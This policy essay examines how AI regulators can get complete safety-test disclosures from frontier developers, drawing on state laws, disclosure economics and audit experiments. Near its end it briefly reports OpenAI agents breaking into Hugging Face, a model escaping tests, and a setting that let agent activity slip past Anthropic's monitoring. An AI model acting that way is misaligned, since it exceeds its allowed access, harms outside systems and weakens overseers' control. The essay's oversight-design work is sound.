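The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt only if it was also reasonable under the circumstances. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

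New York's RAISE Act has the same two bans and the same exception, in almost identical words (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

California and New York both weakened their penalties before their laws took effect. A California Assembly analysis lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

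The state bans also may not cover misleading statements about some cyber evaluations. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. These include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not one in which a model helps a human hacker. The tests in the running example measure how much a model helps attackers, so a misleading statement about them might not be about "catastrophic risk". The statement could still break the law if the developer's published framework promised such tests and the statement misled readers about whether the developer had kept that promise.

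### One answer under seven rules

The table shows the likely result under each rule if the developer knew about the six failures when it wrote "The model passed three cyber evaluations." No court has decided a case like this one.

| Rule | Is the answer unlawful? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US perjury law, if the developer answered under oath | Probably not. The statement is true, and the official could have asked about the other tests. | Five years in prison |
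| US law on false statements and concealment (section 1001) | Probably not, unless a specific rule required the developer to report all its results. | Normally five years in prison |
| US obstruction law, if there was an investigation | Possibly, if prosecutors could prove an improper purpose. | Normally five years in prison |
| US securities rule 10b-5(b), if the developer told investors | Possibly, as a half-truth, if the failures were important to investors and the developer meant to mislead them or was reckless. | No fixed limit on damages |
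| EU AI Act, if the Commission had requested the results | Almost certainly. The answer is incomplete, and negligence is enough. | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the tests concerned catastrophic risk or the developer's framework, and the good-faith exception didn't apply. | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California. | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

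The developer's best defence under the state laws would be that it believed the six failed tests were faulty. It would have to show that the belief was reasonable as well as sincere. A record showing that engineers found the faults before they saw the results would help a lot. If they looked for faults only in the tests that the model failed, the defence would be much weaker.

Some of these outcomes could also change if the question were slightly different. If the regulator had asked for the results of three named tests, and the model had passed all three, the answer would be complete even in the EU.

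### Do penalties improve answers?

As with Cruise's fines, the deterrent effect depends on the chance of discovery. If there is a 10% chance each year that a hidden test failure is discovered, a $1 million penalty adds about $100,000 a year to the expected cost of hiding it. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million, which adds about €60 million a year.

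*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) studies how this risk affects what companies disclose. In its model, a company's value is either high or low and can change at any time, and only the manager sees the changes. Announcing good news hurts the company, perhaps because it reveals secrets to competitors, while announcing bad news does not. If outsiders discover that the value is low, a manager who had kept quiet faces a penalty.

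Because the penalty encourages managers to report bad news, investors treat silence as a fairly good sign, whereas in simple unravelling it is a bad one. Managers with good news can therefore often stay silent and avoid the cost of announcing it. They announce it only when investors severely undervalue the company.

But penalties can't make every manager report bad news in this model. If they did, silence would prove that a company was doing well, and a manager with bad news would gain a lot by staying silent. Marinovic and Varas therefore find that managers report bad news only some of the time. In a version where a whistleblower can investigate for a reward, some concealment remains however large the penalty is, because the whistleblower would have no reason to investigate if nobody ever hid anything.

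A regulator can lose some good news without being worse off. Marinovic and Varas argue that strict laws may inform investors efficiently when the information is commercially sensitive, because a company can then show it is doing well without revealing secrets. AI test logs often contain such secrets. If developers reliably reported serious failures, a regulator could learn something from a quarter without reports.

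How much a regulator would learn depends on what developers have to report. In California, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems and hurt nobody, its developer might not have to report it, so a quarter without reports wouldn't rule out such break-ins.

In another version of the model, the company's business has a fixed end date, such as the expiry of a patent. Managers then delay bad news and release much of it shortly before the end. Marinovic and Varas knew of no tests of this prediction. AI developers replace their models often, so they might hold back a poor test result until a new model was almost ready.

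The evidence from real companies is limited but somewhat encouraging. Marinovic and Varas cite several studies in which managers disclosed bad news early, apparently to avoid lawsuits, but also one suggesting that disclosure itself triggers lawsuits. The study of short interest found that companies withheld less bad news where the risk of lawsuits was higher. This threat may be weaker for AI developers, because shareholders often sue after a share price falls, but a failed safety test may never cause a visible loss.

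The model also penalises silence about bad news, whereas SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies only when a developer says something. Outside the reports that the law requires, a developer can reduce its risk of breaking the ban by saying less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, expected the ban to discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exception reduces this problem for honest companies, though a cautious lawyer might still prefer silence. The EU's approach avoids the problem when the Commission sends a request, because the developer must give a complete answer.

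### Do lawyers make answers narrower?

Lawyers have good reasons to keep a client's answers short. The D.C. Circuit noted in Safavian's case that lawyers commonly advise clients to answer truthfully "but not to volunteer information". A developer that ran ten tests and follows this advice will answer a question about three of them without mentioning the other seven.

Some legal advice on the new AI laws also favours vague wording. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, recommend "plain, nontechnical language" in public statements, because courts are less likely to measure it against a technical definition. They also tell companies to check their statements for words like "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim.

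In 2025 a court allowed shareholders of GM and Cruise to proceed with claims over statements that Cruise's cars had "Level 4" autonomy, because an industry standard defines the term. It rejected their claims over the phrase "fully driverless", which reasonable investors would have taken to mean only that nobody sat in the car as a safety driver. Companies that use precise terms therefore take a legal risk that companies using loose ones can avoid.

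But careful lawyers can also make answers more complete. After Craig's case, Orrick advised companies that voluntarily report problems to the government to check their submissions for missing information. Pao and colleagues recommend using each term consistently in every document and recording the factual basis for each claim about AI before making it. This advice doesn't show how lawyers change replies to AI regulators, since nobody outside the companies sees the earlier drafts. But a developer that followed the advice about records would have a record of the basis for each claim, which a regulator could request.

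## How can questions be written to leave developers less choice?

In the American court cases, a lot depended on the official's exact question. A regulator can't change the law on half-truths, but it can word its questions so that a developer has fewer true answers to choose from.

### How much choice should a developer have?

*The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) studies someone who can prove only some of what they know. It compares letting that person choose freely which facts to show with rules that restrict the choice. Fishman and Hagerty found that the restrictions make disclosure more informative under certain circumstances.

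Farina and colleagues describe a setting in which each fact is either good or bad and only one can be shown. Suppose a regulator lets a developer report one result from a list of tests that the regulator has named. If the list contains one test, the developer has no choice, but if it contains ten, the developer reports a pass whenever it has at least one.

The next table shows how informative the answer is, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. The easy tests are those from the running example, which well-safeguarded models pass 80% of the time and poorly safeguarded ones 40%. Well-safeguarded models pass the hard tests 40% of the time, and poorly safeguarded ones 10%.

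| Tests on the regulator's list | Informativeness with easy tests | Informativeness with hard tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 20 | Below 0.01 | 0.25 |

When tests are easy, the regulator does best to name a single one, because almost any model will pass at least one of several. A single hard test is a poor guide, since even a well-safeguarded model usually fails it. If the developer can choose which of five hard tests to report, it can report a pass for 92% of well-safeguarded models, compared with 41% of poorly safeguarded ones.

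Naming the items in advance can therefore lose useful evidence. Farina and colleagues warn of this for a recruiter who makes every candidate report the same parts of their work history. To set the right limit, an AI regulator would need to know roughly how hard the tests are, and it often won't know this for a new kind of test.

Asking for more results is usually safer than restricting which ones the developer may show, but the extra results only help a regulator whose staff can interpret them. In theory, a reader who reasons correctly always gains from seeing more. Farina and colleagues write that their experiment confirms this. However, when senders had 50 balls to choose from, real readers learned slightly less from three balls than from one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

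### Registering tests before the results are known

A developer can file a plan before it sees any results. The plan names the tests, the model version, the scoring method and the result that would count as dangerous, and the regulator keeps a dated copy. The regulator can then notice if the developer switches to whichever measure or threshold looks best.

Medical researchers have the most experience with limiting this kind of choice. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their outcomes before publication.

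Registration could have this effect because a trial that measures many outcomes can easily show a benefit on one of them by luck. Suppose a treatment does nothing and researchers measure 20 independent outcomes. Under the usual statistical test, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to call those their main outcomes, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%) would have counted as successes, which is almost exactly the old rate.

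The cause of the fall is still open to dispute, because other things changed around 2000, when registration was introduced. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations. For example, researchers compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so there may have been fewer effective treatments to test. Better routine care could also have made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

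Another problem is that 18 of the 25 registered trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list were first funded before 2000, when the US trial register opened. These researchers registered before they published, but probably after they began. Failure is also fairly normal in large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration probably explains some of the fall in successful heart trials, but nobody can tell from these data how much.

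Researchers can also register one outcome and report another. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the researchers' original plans. In 58 of the trials, they found enough missing or unexplained new outcomes to write to the journal, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. A register does little to restrain researchers unless someone reads it and discrepancies have consequences.

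*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The practice matters because, in the paper's own experiments, the choice of scoring method could create an apparent safety finding or reverse it. *Reproducibility* (2025) points out that AI research venues don't require registration. Researchers in other fields mostly recommend it, though they find that it adds stress and makes projects longer.

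*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a plan for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Before deciding whether to release the model, the developer would register the kinds of harm it will test for, how it will choose test cases, how rare a failure the tests should be able to detect and what results would change its decision.

A developer could still register only easy tests. It could also run a test privately, see that the model passes, and then register the test as if it hadn't been run. Much testing is also exploratory, so engineers can't plan it months ahead. Registration therefore works better for the few tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release than for other testing.

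### Listing every test

A regulator can also ask, after testing, for a complete list of the tests that the developer ran on a model and its earlier versions. The list would include tests that the model failed, engineers abandoned or the developer never reported, with a short reason for each. The developer can then no longer hide how many tests it chose from, or omit an awkward test or model version without leaving a gap in the list.

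The running example, with its ten tests, shows how much this could be worth.

| What the regulator receives | Informativeness |
|---|---|
| Three results that the developer picked | 0.30 |
| Three results that the regulator named in advance | 0.62 |
| All ten results | 0.87 |

Kaplan and Irvin's study also illustrates the value of listing the trials that researchers set out to run. They found trials by searching the funder's grant records instead of medical journals. They looked for the main results of 84 trials and found that ten had never been published. Someone who searched only the journals could not have counted those ten.

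In that case, the funder kept the records. An AI developer would write its own list, and it could shorten the list by choosing what to count as one test. The model in the previous section passed four tests and failed six. If its developer described the six failures as variations of a single test, the list would show four passes and one failure. A regulator that accepted this list would be 84% confident in the model's safeguards, when the full results should leave it about 2% confident. The request therefore has to define what counts as one test. One option is to count each combination of task set, model version and settings as a separate test.

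A precise definition makes the list longer, and a large developer's list might have thousands of entries. Officials could manage that many in a spreadsheet they can sort, but not in a letter. The list also can't include tests that nobody ran, and a developer that has to record every failure may try less hard to find out where its model fails.

### A fixed template

With a template, the regulator chooses the measures and comparisons, and every developer fills in the same boxes. This mainly stops developers from choosing flattering comparisons, convenient averages or unusual measures.

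How much readers can learn from a model's test scores depends on what the scores are compared with. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is rough for one test, because the experts had taken a harder version, but the expert scores still give readers a much better idea of the risk.

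Developers don't settle on the same format by themselves. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported results from versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave the margin of error and the other two gave human scores, but none of them gave both. Each company evidently could have provided what the others did, so a template that required both would not have been much of a burden.

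If officials have little time, the template can compress the evidence into a few figures. Farina and colleagues give the examples of nutrition labels and bond ratings, and note that any such summary loses information. For AI safety tests, a regulator could recover some of it with one more figure, by requiring developers to report the result for their worst category next to the average. A developer with an average refusal rate of 98% and a rate of 80% in its worst category would then have to report both.

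A template works badly for risks that its writers didn't foresee. If a model finds a new way to escape from tests, the form may have no box for it, and a developer can complete the form without mentioning the most important thing it knows. An open question at the end helps a little, but the developer chooses how to answer it. Companies may also train their models to do well on the listed tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep some test material under controlled access, which would make such training harder.

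### Putting the standard figure next to the favoured one

Sometimes a developer has a good reason to prefer its own measure. A regulator can allow that measure but require the developer to report the standard one as well.

US companies have long reported "adjusted" earnings, which leave out costs that managers consider unrepresentative. Suppose a company loses $20 million under standard accounting rules, partly because it spent $50 million closing factories. It may report an adjusted profit of $30 million. That figure could be a better guide to next year's earnings, unless the company closes factories every year.

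Since 2003, SEC rules have required a company that announces adjusted earnings to also give the closest standard figure and show how it got from one to the other. In an earnings release, the standard figure must be at least as prominent as the adjusted one, so a company can't put an adjusted profit in the headline and the standard loss in a footnote.

The rules seem to have changed what companies published. Entwistle, Feltham and Mbagwu (2006), in *Financial Reporting Regulation and the Reporting of Pro Forma Earnings*, compared press releases by large US companies from 2001 and 2003. Fewer companies reported adjusted earnings in 2003, and those that did displayed them less prominently. But several big accounting scandals and a major new law came between those years, so the rules may not have caused all of the change.

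*SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (Kolev, Marquardt and McVay, 2008) found that after the SEC stepped in, the costs that companies left out were generally more likely to be one-off, as they should be. But more of the costs classed as "special items", a category meant for unusual costs, turned out to be recurring. This suggests that managers had moved ordinary costs into the category where leaving them out looked most reasonable.

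An AI developer can similarly choose between versions of a test. OpenAI's 2025 report on its model o3 used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the new model seemed no better at solving laboratory problems. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

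A reader with both sets of figures would have seen that the first version was probably too easy to show the improvement. But Reed and colleagues note that SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had no agreed standard figure to report. OpenAI also made another test harder than its designers had, and explained the change clearly. In a young field, a regulator may itself have to choose the standard figure before it can require developers to report it.

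### Signing for completeness

None of these formats helps much if a developer can leave part of an answer blank and later claim that it misunderstood the question. A regulator can ask a named senior employee to sign a statement that the answer includes everything the question covers. It can also say in advance how it will interpret unexplained blanks.

A selective answer is legally riskier if an executive must sign a statement that it is complete. Suppose a developer ran ten cyber evaluations and reports only that "The model passed three cyber evaluations". That is true and, in the United States, probably lawful in most settings. If an executive who knew about the other seven also signed "These are all the cyber evaluations we ran", that would be an ordinary false statement. The signature also makes a narrow reading of the question harder to defend, provided the form defines its terms.

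Suppose a regulator names three tests, and the developer reports passing two and leaves the third blank. The regulator will be 80% confident in the model's safeguards if it ignores the blank, but 57% confident if it treats the blank as a failure. A developer whose model failed the third test gains from leaving out the result only if it expects the regulator to ignore the blank, so the regulator can remove that incentive by announcing that it will count blanks as failures.

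Assuming the worst about every blank would be unfair, because the developer may not have run the test, the test may not apply to its model, or the details may be too dangerous to send. A form can offer each of these reasons as a separate answer, so that regulators assume the worst only when a developer gives no reason. The person who signs the form is then accountable for an answer such as "We did not run this test", and the regulator can respond by asking the developer to run it.

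The evidence for this format is mostly indirect, and some of it suggests that the format may help only a little. Farina and colleagues simulated a rule that forbids blanks, using the version of their urn experiment in which each sender had one ball. If readers behaved as before, informativeness stayed at 0.32. If readers interpreted every visible ball correctly on average, it rose to 0.34.

The gain was so small partly because the rule would also force the deception-averse senders to show good balls from the bad urn, which they had been withholding. Similarly, engineers may leave out a flattering result because they think the test was faulty. A form that requires every result should give them room to explain why they distrust a particular one.

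A signature also can't guarantee that the signer knows the facts. Cruise's crash report went through a paralegal who said he didn't know about the dragging, and he could have certified it as complete in good faith. An executive who has to sign has a reason to check the facts first, but only if signing carelessly has consequences.

### What the AI reporting templates contain

AI developers and regulators already have four templates that use parts of the five formats. Two are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The other two come from researchers and are voluntary.

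| Format | EU documentation form | EU model report | STREAM | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration before results | No | Partly | Partly | No, left to separate registers |
| Complete list of tests | No | Partly | No | No |
| Fixed template | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, but no field is compulsory |
| Standard figure beside the favoured one | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Signed completeness and a stated reading of blanks | No | No | Partly | Partly |

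The Code's documentation form has set fields for facts such as a model's size, its training data and the energy used to train it. But the form doesn't cover the results of safety tests, where developers have the most to gain from choosing how to present the facts.

Developers of the most powerful models must send the AI Office a model report that includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. They must also explain how the scores compare with human performance, other versions of the model and other test settings, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison. For each relevant evaluation, they must supply at least five randomly chosen examples, so they can't show only the ones they prefer. The report comes closer to a complete list than the other templates do, but the developer decides which results are relevant.

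Developers that sign the Code also have to set out in a safety framework how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code. It has separate headings for this judgement and for the contents of model reports. Writing down criteria before testing works a little like registration, but it doesn't commit the developer to particular tests, and loosely worded criteria would leave it plenty of choice once it had the results.

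*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed standard for one kind of evidence, question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria and a three-page template. To meet the criteria in full, a developer has to state, for instance, which model version it tested, which safeguards were on and whether it set its danger thresholds before or after the test. If it used only some of a test's questions, it has to explain how it chose them.

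But a developer apparently gets full marks for stating whether it registered its criteria in advance, even if it didn't. A developer that departed from a test designer's recommended method has to mention and justify the change, but it doesn't have to give the score under the original method. Under this rule, readers of the o3 report would have learned that a harder version of the virology test existed (once SecureBio had published it), but not that o3 did better than o1 on it.

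STREAM handles missing information fairly well. A missing item scores zero, and for some items, such as tests under alternative conditions, a developer has to say so if it did none. If it withholds dangerous details, it has to show them to an independent body that will vouch for them. However, nobody has to vouch for the whole report, and the criteria apply only to the tests that the developer chose to include. McCaslin and colleagues' example of a good answer even mentions "unreported internal testing" of 12 threat scenarios as important evidence. Mentioning this testing is more open than leaving it out, but readers learn only the developer's conclusion.

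Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied 23 of its criteria to the three companies' reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. Each of 16 criteria was partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. The missing items included sample questions and a clear statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The lack of that statement is more serious for a regulator, because a developer that never specifies which results would be concerning can interpret almost any result as reassuring.

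Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a system that gathers published results from many sources into one standard record, so nobody has to fill in a new form. It flags missing details and shows where organisations report different scores for the same model and test. A developer's preferred figure can therefore appear beside a less flattering one, if someone else has published one. Readers still have to decide for themselves what the missing details mean.

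Reuel and colleagues kept the fields optional because evaluators had largely ignored earlier forms that asked for extra work. Many were therefore left blank. Across about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic detail that an outsider would need to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside groups had filled in 16.6% of these details and the developers had filled in none.

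Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of these gaps will come from innocent differences in how they ran the tests, but a regulator with only one developer's score can't tell whether another organisation's score would differ from it by that much.

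## How should a regulator choose which answers to check?

A fixed template and a signed statement of completeness make it hard for a developer to leave something out without lying, but the regulator still has to find out who has lied. A regulator with 30 long replies can't rerun every test, so it can check only a few answers, and developers will write their replies with those checks in mind.

### One check and two scores

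Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can check only one fact. A speaker knows all the facts and wants the listener to say yes regardless of what they are. The listener announces in advance a rule meant to minimize mistakes. The speaker can lie about anything the listener doesn't check and faces no penalty if caught, so speakers with a bad case always claim to have a good one.

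Suppose a model has two safety scores, one for refusing to help hackers and one for staying inside its test environment. The scores are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The model deserves approval if the scores add up to at least 1, but the regulator has time to check only one.

| Rule | How the regulator goes wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always check the first score and approve if it is at least 1/2 | The other score may be much better or much worse | 1/4 |
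| Ask for both scores, check one at random and approve if the claim is true | An undeserving developer exaggerates one score, and half the time the regulator checks the other | 1/4 |
| Let the developer prove one score and approve if it is at least 2/3 | Some models have one high score and one very low one, and some deserving models have two middling scores | 1/6 |

The cut-off of 2/3 minimizes the regulator's total error rate. With a cut-off of t, between 1/2 and 1, the regulator wrongly rejects a share (2t − 1)²/2 of all models and wrongly approves a share (1 − t)². At t = 2/3, the total is 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6. A cut-off of 1/2 would bring the error rate back to 1/4.

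No other rule does better. Suppose three models have scores of 0.6 and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and 0.3 and 0.6. Only the first deserves approval. But whichever score the regulator checks after hearing "0.6 and 0.6", the developer of one of the other two models could have made the same claim and passed the check. So under any rule, the chances of a mistake on these three models add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein fit enough such groups of three into the range of possible scores to prove that the error rate can't fall below 1/6.

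### When a random check works better

Now suppose the model takes three tests, is equally likely to pass or fail each one, and deserves approval if it passes at least two. The regulator can again check only one result.

The best fixed rule gets two of the eight possible combinations wrong, an error rate of 1/4. For example, the regulator could approve any model whose developer can prove it passed test 1 or test 2, but it would then approve some models that passed no other test.

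The regulator does better if the developer has to name two tests that it says the model passed, and a coin toss decides which one the regulator checks. A deserving model always gets through. In three of the eight combinations, the model passed only one test. The developer then names that test and a failed one, and the model gets through half the time. The error rate is therefore 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/16.

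The coin toss helps because the developer has to commit itself on two results before it knows which one the regulator will inspect. In the two-score example, the regulator does better with a demanding cut-off because a high enough score can be convincing by itself, which a pass on one ordinary test can never be.

A regulator can sometimes improve a fixed rule by limiting which evidence counts. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) is about a speaker who chooses what evidence to show. Suppose a model deserves approval if it passed at least three of five tests, but the regulator has time to look at only two results, which the developer chooses. If the regulator accepts any two passes, it is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible combinations of results. If it accepts only two passes that are adjacent on its list of tests, it is wrong in 5. But this rule looks arbitrary,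 and the regulator would have trouble defending it to a developer whose model passed only tests 1, 3 and 5.

### What a fine adds

In these examples, a developer that lies and gets caught is no worse off than one that admitted its model was unsafe. A fine changes that. Suppose approval is worth G to the developer, the fine is F and a random check exposes the lie with probability q. Lying pays only if

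(1 − q) × G > q × F

With a coin toss, q is 1/2, so any fine larger than the value of approval removes the reason to lie. The random check's error rate then falls to zero in both examples, and the check does better than the cut-off of 2/3. The fine has to be more than four times what the developer gains by lying if the regulator checks only one claim in five, and more than 99 times if it checks one in 100.

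The calculation assumes that the regulator recognises a lie when it checks one and that it imposes the fine. The calculation also applies only to false statements. If a developer truthfully writes "The model passed three cyber evaluations" and the regulator checks one of the three, it will find a pass.

### Checking for what is missing

To find omissions, a regulator has to start from the developer's records instead of its answer. Suppose the developer in the running example ran ten tests, lists the four that the model passed and signs a statement that the list is complete. A regulator that reruns tests from the list will confirm all four results. If it instead picks test runs at random from the computer logs and checks whether they are on the list, it will probably find one that is missing.

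| Log entries that the regulator checks | One of ten tests omitted | Three omitted | Six omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 53% | 87% |
| 3 | 30% | 71% | 97% |

Three checks are therefore nearly always enough to expose this developer, but they would usually miss a single embarrassing failure. The method also depends on logs that the developer can't secretly edit. Records of computing power use could help, because they show that something ran even if nobody reported it. But a small test uses so little computing power that it could easily go unnoticed among a large developer's other work.

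### Should the regulator or the developer pick?

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested Glazer and Rubinstein's ideas on 540 people at the University of Nottingham. A sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and reported their values to a receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then accepted or rejected the hand. Senders always wanted the hand accepted, while receivers earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in some sessions and at least 9 in others.

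Some receivers saw no cards, some chose one card to see, and others saw a card that the sender chose. The table shows how often receivers made the right decision.

| Total needed for a good hand | No card | Receiver chose the card | Sender chose the card | Best that theory predicts with one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 52% | 78% | 77% | 81% |
| 9 | 64% | 87% | 83% | 89% |

Receivers did clearly better when they saw a card, but who chose the card made no significant difference. When senders chose, they showed their higher card 96% of the time, so receivers could judge whether even that card was good enough. Receivers who chose for themselves caught more lies, but they accepted too readily when they found none. Burdea and colleagues suggest that choosing the card may have given these receivers an illusion of control.

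These receivers checked the card with the higher claimed value only 65% of the time. In the version that required a total of 11, they would have been right 85% of the time if they had always checked that card and accepted only when its claimed value was true and at least 7, and the claimed total was at least 11. A regulator might similarly check the result that matters most to a developer's case before checking minor ones.

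Burdea and colleagues warn that control over the check may matter more in other settings. AI evaluation is probably one such setting. Their senders had only two cards, so they couldn't pick from a large pool. When a developer can pick from a large pool, as in the running example, the regulator learns almost nothing from a single pass.

A regulator could also give extra attention to results that only just meet its standard. In the experiment, when receivers could choose which card to check and needed a total of 11, senders with bad hands claimed exactly 11 in 42% of cases. Developers might respond to this extra attention by exaggerating a little more.

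### Who should do the checking?

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat exaggerated in much the same way, with help from their auditors. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random.

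| | Usual system | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | Very little oversight | Independent engineers remeasured 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

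A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so under the usual system many auditors probably never took all the measurements. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while independent engineers found that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

The trial cut the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limits from 29% to about 5%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the trial plants, so the improvement didn't come from hiring auditors who were more honest.

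The trial plants also polluted less. Their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants', mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. A few extreme readings account for part of this, and when Duflo and colleagues capped them, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst polluters, so plants slightly over the limit had less reason to act.

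Nobody can tell from the trial which change mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. Auditors' readings rose sharply just when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since auditors could have kept the money and continued to invent readings.

AI regulators could copy the repeat checks fairly easily. A saved copy of a model doesn't change from day to day as pollution does, so a second evaluator can rerun a test under identical conditions. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases.

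### When do more informants help?

A regulator can also ask several people who know about the same model. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition between the parties to learn all the relevant facts. For a less sophisticated or less informed decision-maker, competition generally isn't enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

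In the running example, a developer whose model passed four of ten tests shows the four passes. If someone with the same records wants the model blocked, they will show the six failures, so even an official who takes everything at face value will see all ten results. A second informant who also wants the model approved would show only the same four passes.

Rival developers have opposed interests when the question is whether one company's model is dangerous. But they may all prefer lenient rules, so none has much reason to mention that a test they all use is too easy. They also can't see each other's internal results, so they are most useful as informants about released models and what a company tells its customers.

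Outside evaluators have no inherent reason to oppose a developer. If they depend on it for their next invitation, they may be tempted to go easy on it, as Gujarat's auditors did. A regulator could give them a reason to look harder by paying them for each omission they prove, but they might then report many trivial ones.

Employees often know about all ten tests, but they may own shares in the company or fear for their jobs. An employee's report can still help the regulator decide what to check, even if it proves nothing. If one of 30 answers is false, a single random check has about a 3% chance of finding it. If a tip identifies the false answer half the time, checking the answer it points to has a 50% chance.

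### How independent are the current arrangements?

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators can use a developer's internal systems and documents and talk to its staff, with access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two so far. In one, METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring. In the other, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

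Evaluators inside a company can find problems that nobody would think to ask about. At Anthropic, METR discovered that changing one setting made the company's systems misclassify AI agents' activity, which was then much less likely to be monitored. At OpenAI, the evaluators had only six days on site and couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

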